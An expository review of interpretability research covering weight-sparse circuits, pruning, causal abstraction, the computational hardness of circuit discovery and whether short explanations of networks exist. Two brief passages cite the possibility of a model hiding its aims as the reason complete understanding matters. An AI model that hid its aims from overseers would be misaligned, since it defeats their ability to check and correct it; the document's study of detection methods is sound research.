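In one task, a string opens with `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with the same type of quotation mark. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both opening marks, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to attend to the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the output.

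Suppose the type neuron gives +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening mark. If the other tokens contribute nothing, the head writes +0.9, which favours a double quote, or −0.9, which favours a single one.

The circuit uses about a fifth of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the two attention channels have to the rest of the model. Only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning throughout the training text.

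A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average over ten tokens is 0.1 with one opening bracket and 0.2 with two. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a nested list of that length for a flat one.

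The unpruned model does make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also makes it close a flat list twice, as the explanation predicts. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because they concern errors on inputs the researchers had not used to find the explanation. The explanation still leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the researchers treated as redundant or secondary.

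The three circuits were chosen by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The third, which tracks the type of a variable, is only partly readable.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Across the tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. Each circuit was sufficient, since it could do its task with every other node frozen at that node's average activation. It was also necessary, since freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged the full model's performance.

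For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, because its connections can go in more places.

But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, and zeros scattered among them save little time. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

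Limiting only the activations takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few MLP neurons in each group can be active at once. Its neurons mostly respond to one recognisable thing each, and making the model moderately wider compensates for the limit. Limiting activations makes neurons easier to label but leaves the weights between them dense.

### Circuits that do the task differently from the model

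*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had none. The circuits looked readable, but several tests showed that they did not match what the models were doing.

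One test used a nonsensical task, in which the circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, which requires "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. So pruning can produce a small circuit for behaviour that the model does not have.

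In the pruned circuit for "he" and "she", one head attends equally to every token, whereas in the full model it attends strongly to the name. A person who read the circuit would therefore miss an important step of the model's computation. The circuit still works because the nodes it keeps are active only on names, so the head's attention to other tokens doesn't matter. Other nodes also change their meaning, including one that distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

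The clearest failure is on new inputs. The model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first person named. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish the two rules, and the full model got 81% of them right. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting values, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of those circuits followed the wrong rule and failed on the same-gender sentences.

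If several parts of a model partly cancel, pruning lets the search delete only those that push towards the wrong answer. Rescaling makes this worse by magnifying whatever is left, as it does after a head is ablated. When Drori held the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

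In a comment on the post, someone who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits by letting an adversary restore any mixture of the deleted nodes, as VPD does. Few small circuits are likely to pass this test, since the six-piece VPD circuit for "The princess lost" failed it.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and says the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. The results also do not show that the quote and bracket circuits are wrong. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, and later suspected that freezing them at their averages would have been more faithful. But freezing usually gave larger circuits in these models, and even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has stronger support than most because it predicted errors in the unpruned model. The average 16-fold reduction has no such support,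 since it depends on the pruning method for all 20 tasks.

### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight to find the texts on which doing so changes the model's predictions. The rest of the model stays in place, which avoids the problem of a circuit that works only on its own.

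One program sets a single weight to zero, runs the model on a large body of text and finds the positions where the predictions change most. It gives a language model these positions, with eight tokens on either side, and the language model writes up to 100 short Python functions as possible descriptions of them. One successful function for a weight in an OpenAI model returns "true" when the current token is `import` or `from`.

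To test a function, the program removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where the function returns "true". The recovery score is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

where L_0 is the original loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss after the partial restoration. A second score, called the inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the function returns "false". The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. It must be at least 0.75, and the function may not be true at more than half of all positions.

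Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. Restoring it where the function is true undoes 0.0009 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0002. The recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8 and the description passes. The two amounts can add up to more than 0.0010 because a change at one position affects later ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from two sparse models, the Python model from OpenAI and Drori's story model. For comparison, they used a dense version of the story model and the 70-million-parameter Pythia. They also tested each function on text that the language model had not seen:

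| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Their summary reports that one short description can account for 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights. The last column shows the lower rates from the strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal does the most damage pass this test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points on a looser test, but the four models stayed in the same order.

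Describing a neuron's individual weights can add detail to a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in the story model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Its weights show that it also responds negatively to "thought" and "believed", and that punctuation affects it separately. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, a function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because that token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. A function that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

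The test covers only where a weight matters, such as at `import`. The descriptions don't explain what the weight does to the prediction, so nobody could work out the model's output from them. Most nonzero weights also failed the strictest test, though some may have roles that a short function about nearby tokens cannot express. The low rates for dense models do not show that those models are unreadable. Their features usually involve many weights at once, so a single weight is probably the wrong unit to describe.

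### Removing weights after training

Training a weight-sparse model takes much more compute than pruning, which removes weights from a finished model. Researchers could avoid most of that compute if pruned models were as readable as weight-sparse ones. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether they are, using a vision transformer, a model that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy.

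The remaining weights were more modular, meaning the neurons divided more cleanly into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. On Zhang's scale, modularity rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

Pruning did not make the computation simpler. For each of 100 types of image, such as pictures of alligators, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions. These circuits made up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. Zhang guarded against the faults that Drori found, partly by limiting how much rescaling could magnify the remaining nodes. Without that limit, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original's.

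The circuits did contain three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Part of the 16-fold difference in the OpenAI result could have a similar cause, since Gao and colleagues measure circuits by their edges and a weight-sparse model has fewer edges per node. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks, which suggests that sparse training does simplify circuits to some extent.

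Zhang's proposed explanation is that a model trained with few connections can learn a computation that works within that limit, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation the model learned without it. Nobody has tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

Pruning without further training can also change what the surviving parts do. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of the MLP neurons from GPT-2. All 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit remained, but the name-mover heads attended mostly to "John" instead of "Mary". Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. The result comes from a single random seed, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

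A middle course is to continue training a finished model while penalising complexity. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied this to attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They penalised every link through which one token passes information to another, but only as long as the model's loss stayed near a set target. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.44% of the links remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for simple tasks used up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

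This fits Zhang's suggestion that the pressure has to be applied during training. But the weights stay dense, and the new circuits belong to the retrained model. They show that a model can do nearly as well with far fewer links, but not that the original model didn't use the other links.

### From a sparse model to an existing one

The same gap separates every weight-sparse model from the dense models people use. A readable model of equal skill would show that readable weights can perform the task, but not that anyone can read the weights of the existing model, which may perform it in another way. In the D-RASP experiments, for example, one copying model used two different programs at different stages of its training and copied equally well with both.

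Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. Both tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and the long lists that caused errors in the bracket circuit also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But these shared errors don't show that the mechanisms are the same, because a dense model might average over the text as the bracket circuit does, or it might fail on long lists for some other reason.

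Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two types of model with "bridges". They train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of translators before every attention and MLP layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. The training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other for matching the dense model's predictions. With four attention layers and four MLP layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model computes each layer, but the training covers only the hybrids that switch once.

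In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type node to its value for a single quote, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make `return True` look like the start of a `while` loop, had a weaker effect.

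The researchers call these results preliminary. The results cover two tasks and one four-layer dense model, and the researchers picked the nodes by hand. A successful edit shows that a direction in the dense model represents the type of quote, but the dense model could still compute and use that information through different steps than the sparse circuit does. A stronger test would be to use the sparse circuit to predict the dense model's errors on inputs where the two mechanisms would give different outputs.

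Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the existing weights instead. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they replace each weight matrix W with a product of two mostly empty matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few dimensions and writes to a few others. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights, and their method used less than 1% as much text. They also applied it to single matrices in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

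Yan and colleagues found circuits in a weight-sparse model they trained and in their factored version of GPT-2. Removing the weight-sparse model's circuits barely hurt performance on two of four tasks, while the factored model's circuits were necessary on all four. But they trained the weight-sparse model without limiting its activations, so it differs from OpenAI's.

This approach changes the weights somewhat but stays much closer to the original model. Whether it makes the weights readable is less clear. The units connect to few dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, but those dimensions have no guaranteed meaning of their own. Yan and colleagues examined six units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.

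### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defends the goal of completely understanding neural networks in the December 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's team was then moving towards more practical aims. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, which a programmer can misinterpret. A debugger shows the whole state of the program and quickly exposes assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Gao thinks complete understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be hiding its aims.

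The essay also argues that understanding should outlast today's models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new type of system will break it. On this view, weight-sparse models are useful even if they never become competitive. An interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, could reveal patterns that make the next model easier to interpret. Gao considers having to train a new model a drawback of the method, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

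Gao cites as progress that sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour similar in complexity to that of the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 heads. The comparison favours the newer work, because the earlier researchers studied a model that was not trained to be readable. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. He also concedes that randomly chosen neurons are much less readable than those in the published circuits, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

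One commenter replied that people can't fully understand a model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The commenter argued that looking up the details one question at a time would not solve this, since an answer is reliable only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, and gave the example of attention heads that take over when others fail.

That is a strong objection to certainty about a whole model, but a weaker one to explanations with a known error rate. Engineers can rely on large programs that no one person fully understands because each part has a description that others can test. A few parts of weight-sparse models have such descriptions. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and no result from a small model trained on simple Python can rule that out.

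## Whether an explanation can be found and whether it is unique

The pruning algorithms used to find D-RASP programs and weight-sparse circuits return a small set of parts, but they don't guarantee that it is the smallest set or the only one that works. There are too many sets to try them all. A network with 30 neurons has about a billion subsets of neurons, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰.

### Which circuit searches are hard

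Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid trying them all. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers like a transformer's MLP layers. In one of their problems, the searcher receives a network M, an input x and a number u, and has to find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output by itself:

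C(x) = M(x), with |C| ≤ u

They call C a sufficient circuit. Finding one is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, a huge family of other problems could be solved that efficiently too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Explaining the weights requires a circuit that matches the network on every input, which is even harder to find than one that matches on a single input. A program can rewrite the single-input problem as a list of true-or-false conditions and pass it to existing solvers, which often do well in practice, but this can't be done for the every-input problem. The problem remains hard even if the search is limited to shallow networks or a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is accepted. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so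 that removing the set is certain to break the behaviour.

Some searches are easy, such as listing the neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. A program can also quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The program puts the neurons in any order and tests the output with different numbers of them removed from the front. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron turns a right output wrong. By halving the range at each step, the program can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing.

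Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of automatic circuit discovery. One common method tests each part in turn and removes it if doing so has little effect. Because this method runs so quickly, it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs the search did not use.

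### Trained networks and the worst case

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Hardness proofs use networks designed to encode another difficult problem, and ordinary training may never produce such networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods so often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large.

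That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the search. Drori's pruned circuits, for example, went wrong because the program could delete only the parts that pushed towards the wrong answer. A known structure can also make a hard problem manageable. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied the related problem of checking whether a classifier can do without some of its inputs. This is intractable in general but feasible for a particular digit classifier because it is a decision tree.

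The hardness results also concern small circuits, but a readable explanation doesn't have to use the smallest one. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation algorithm for modular addition by recognising waves in the weights, without searching through sets of neurons. Even after a circuit is found, someone still has to work out what its parts do. So the theorems make it very unlikely that any program could quickly find the smallest circuit in every network, but they give little evidence about whether researchers can find readable explanations of the networks that training produces.

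### Circuits with a proof

A circuit that matches a network on a sample of inputs may fail on inputs that are almost the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits with a proof that covers a whole region of inputs. They use verifiers, which are programs that prove limits on a network's output. Their first guarantee is that

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of x

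where δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. To check it, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and have the verifier limit the difference between the two outputs.

Hadad and colleagues' other guarantee covers the values that replace the removed parts, since a circuit's score can depend on them. The circuit's output must stay close to the network's for any replacement values that some input in the region could produce in those parts.

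They tested their method on image classifiers that verification researchers use as benchmarks, not on language models. Circuits from the usual sampling methods did much worse, and even tiny changes to the input could make them disagree with the network.

Hadad and colleagues also separate several meanings of "minimal", using a toy network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for an operation that gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has six nodes:

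| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

The output combines all six with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output always equals x₂.

The circuit of the first five nodes is quasi-minimal, because it gives the right output and removing v₁ breaks it. In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing any single node breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. The circuit {v₂, v₄} contains no smaller circuit that works, but it is not the smallest, since v₁ works alone. A program that tests one node at a time could therefore stop at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which is three times as large as necessary.

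Stronger guarantees need more tests. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten tests, while ensuring that every part of the circuit matters can take on the order of a million. Each test may need its own run of the verifier, which is why the size of the network matters so much. Even a proof about a circuit doesn't explain what its parts mean.

### Several circuits for one network

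The toy network has many exact explanations. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 give the right output on every input. Five of these contain no smaller set that works: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that join v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} would both have a perfect faithfulness score, but they lead to different explanations. Someone who found v₁ would report that the network reads x₂ and ignores x₁, while someone who found v₂ and v₄ would report that it mixes the two inputs and then uses x₁ to undo the mixing.

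In 2025 Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks. They used Boolean (true-or-false) tasks and networks small enough to search through all the candidate circuits and algorithms. Many explanations passed the usual tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that this result applies to both of the field's main strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Either way, a circuit can fit several algorithms and an algorithm can fit several circuits.

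A stricter test, which also checks that changing nodes outside the circuit has no effect, can eliminate some of the alternatives. In the full toy network, switching any one node between 0 and 1 reverses the output. The v₁ circuit wrongly implies that changing v₂ would have no effect, and {v₂, v₄} wrongly implies the same about v₁. Only the complete set of six nodes passes. Similarly, the circuit for "The princess lost" grew from six pieces to 150 when Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary to the search. Some of the ambiguity in circuit studies comes from testing only whether a circuit is sufficient, and stricter tests tend to produce longer explanations.

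### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires the network to respond to changes in its internal state as the algorithm would respond to changes in the corresponding variables.

One standard test uses a task with four objects. The answer is "yes" if the first two objects match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two variables, L for "the first pair matches" and R for "the second pair matches", and outputs "yes" when they are equal. For the input square, square, star, moon, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". For a second input that begins square, circle, L is false. Copying that value of L into the first calculation makes both variables false, so the answer becomes "yes".

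If the network uses this algorithm, some part of its activations should hold L. Copying that part from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to "yes". Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and record how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The variable need not sit in particular neurons, so the researchers pass the activations h through a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the resulting numbers and then reverse the map:

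h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_first), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_second))

A training program adjusts φ to make the swaps succeed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes how Geiger and colleagues applied this method to a network trained on the four-object task. They could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal them.

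### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

The result depends heavily on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
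- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. The second, for instance, is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored.

The second and third conditions allow the map to act as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the numbers that φ produces can identify which inputs took part in a swap. Every output can be produced by some set of activations, so φ⁻¹ can turn the swapped numbers into activations that give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

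Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the four-object task, swaps made with rotations worked much less often in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. This difference seemed to show where the network handled the two comparisons, but it disappeared with flexible nonlinear maps, which made the swaps work almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible maps succeeded more than 80% of the time even on networks with random weights.

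The researchers then tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

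The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. For the four-object task, the team also tried an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step. All the maps scored about 50% on it, and the researchers suspect the maps were not powerful enough. In the language experiment, the map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data.

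The philosophers Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised a similar problem. They argued that, on simple definitions of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always pair the object's states with the steps of a program.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines carrying out an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, such as linear ones. A practical reason to prefer linear maps is that later parts of the network can probably also easily read any information that a linear map can extract.

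But allowing only linear maps could hide real variables. Some small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, store symbols in a way that linear maps cannot separate. As of August 2025, no case of this was known in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

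Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Suppose the new neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", the verb direction is −0.5 for both because both are singular, and the model outputs "are" when the verb direction is above zero. A map can combine the neuron and the verb direction into a single direction halfway between them. Copying the value along this direction from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both the neuron and the verb direction. The verb direction is then 0.5, so the model outputs "The man next to the counter are". The swap makes the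 model appear to use gender to choose the verb, but only because the map combined the two directions.

In this example the mistake is easy to catch, because the unedited model writes "is" after both subjects. It would be much harder to catch if the false variable belonged to an algorithm that gave the right answers. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful explanation must pass the swap test, but passing it is not enough.

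### Demanding more of an explanation

Researchers can also keep flexible maps and test them on new inputs. A lookup table should fail on inputs it was not built for, as the map did with unfamiliar names. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse model passed a test of this kind when it predicted the full model's mistakes on long lists. But new inputs will not expose every false match. The link between gender and verbs could work just as well in new sentences, since the same two directions would be present.

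*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* draws on the philosophy of representation to set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can sometimes be wrong. The gender neuron meets the first condition but not the second. To establish use, a researcher has to show that the information reaches the output through the network's own connections, not only through a link that the map supplies. This is a reason to study weights as well as activations, since the neuron's lack of outgoing weights is enough to show that the network does not use its information.

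### When two explanations count as the same

Some explanations that appear to disagree may differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva developed an approximate test, called congruity, that checks whether two models share an explanation without requiring anyone to write it down.

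The test makes altered versions of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation the same. It then measures how well a linear map can convert the activations of one version into those of another. If the two models share an explanation, versions of the same model should be no more alike than versions of different models. Each of n rounds makes two comparisons, and s counts how often the versions of the same model are closer. The score is

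congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if versions of the same model are closer in 10 of them, 0.6 if they are closer in 14, and 0 if they are closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tried this test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs, four that sort and two that count, to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from two different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs built from a sorting program and a counting program averaged only 0.01, so the test also detected partial similarity.

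They then compared language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, while the Pythia models share a different one. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only speculate about the reason.

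If the test is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the result to a larger one. Sun and Toneva found, for example, that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters were equivalent on this task. But the test requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in circuit discovery could affect the score. They also warn that linear comparisons may not suit curved representations. And a high score shows only that two models share an explanation, which people could still find unreadable.

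### Whether there has to be one true explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one of these levels as the real one. The firing of a nerve cell can help explain behaviour, and can itself be explained by channels in the cell's membrane. On their view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them predict, change and understand the network for a given purpose.

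This is convincing when the explanations are compatible. Someone can describe a modular-addition network by its general method of narrowing down the answers or by the more detailed clock or pizza formula, and both descriptions can be true. It is less convincing for the toy network, where one circuit implies that the network mixes in x₁ and then cancels it, and another implies that it never uses x₁. Those explanations predict different results when someone changes a node, so an experiment can test them.

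A model can still be explained if more than one explanation fits it, but none can be called the one true explanation. A description that predicts the model's output on new inputs is useful even if another does so equally well. Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for conclusions about what a part of the model is for. Someone who concludes from a circuit that a model is not hiding its aims would also have to rule out other circuits that pass the same tests but support the opposite conclusion.

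## Whether a short explanation must exist

Several researchers have tried to determine from general principles, without analysing any particular network, whether a readable explanation must exist. The arguments in favour show at most that a network has a description shorter than its weights, which could still be far too long to read. The arguments against mostly show that nobody could hold a complete explanation in mind at once.

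### The compression argument

Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on parameter decomposition, argued in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie that a short description must exist. The argument, from the transcript *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, goes like this:

1. Some networks have more weights than training examples but still do well on new examples.
2. A function fitted to data keeps working on new data only if it is simple, in the sense of having a description shorter than the data.
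3. So the algorithm inside such a network has a description shorter than the network's weights.

Bushnaq compares GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, to a polynomial with as many adjustable coefficients. The polynomial could match its training text but would fail on any other text, because it is in effect a lookup table. GPT-3 works on new text, so Bushnaq concludes that it must be simpler than its number of weights suggests.

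Counting a network's weights can overstate its complexity because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, a network might compute y = abx, where a and b are weights. If y = 6x fits the data, any a and b whose product is 6 will work, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, so the two weights act as one. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, extends this idea to large networks. In Bushnaq's rough account, each independent direction in which the weights can change without worsening the fit reduces the effective number of weights by one.

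The modular-addition network fits the argument well. It has more than 200,000 weights, judging by its published dimensions, and was trained on about 3,830 pairs of numbers. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of the training answers would take only about 26,000 bits. The network got nearly all the pairs it wasn't trained on right, and it did contain a short algorithm.

Language models generally don't satisfy the first premise. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, more than its number of weights. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, nearly 1,900 for each weight. With that much data, success on new text doesn't imply that the weights have a shorter description. A straight line fitted to 1,000 points predicts new points well, but nothing shorter than its two parameters describes it. Language models may still have many redundant weights, but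 researchers would have to measure the redundancy because they can't infer it from the models' performance.

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is modest. If 99% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model were redundant, 80 million would remain. Bushnaq expects much more, and thinks people will discover new algorithms for language inside trained models, just as they had to discover the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into waves. Bushnaq expects them to then write a decent language program by hand. But when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model in 2026, the full list of pieces was no shorter than the original matrices.

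### From short to understandable

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state an assumption that they think the whole field depends on, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that people can understand most of what is important.

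The principle is a conjecture, offered without supporting arguments. Others would still have to define its main terms, including what an explanatory complexity class is and how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. It was inspired by the physicist David Deutsch's comparison of minds with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other, given enough time, notes and tools. But simulating something is easier than understanding it. A person could carry out every multiplication in a transformer on paper without understanding why it works.

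The principle would be false if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. Such concepts are hard to tell from ones that nobody has worked out yet. In the 2023 debate, Segerie pointed out that researchers studying the chess program AlphaZero had found the human concepts they looked for but no new ones. Later that year, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions involving them. People can therefore learn at least some concepts that look alien.

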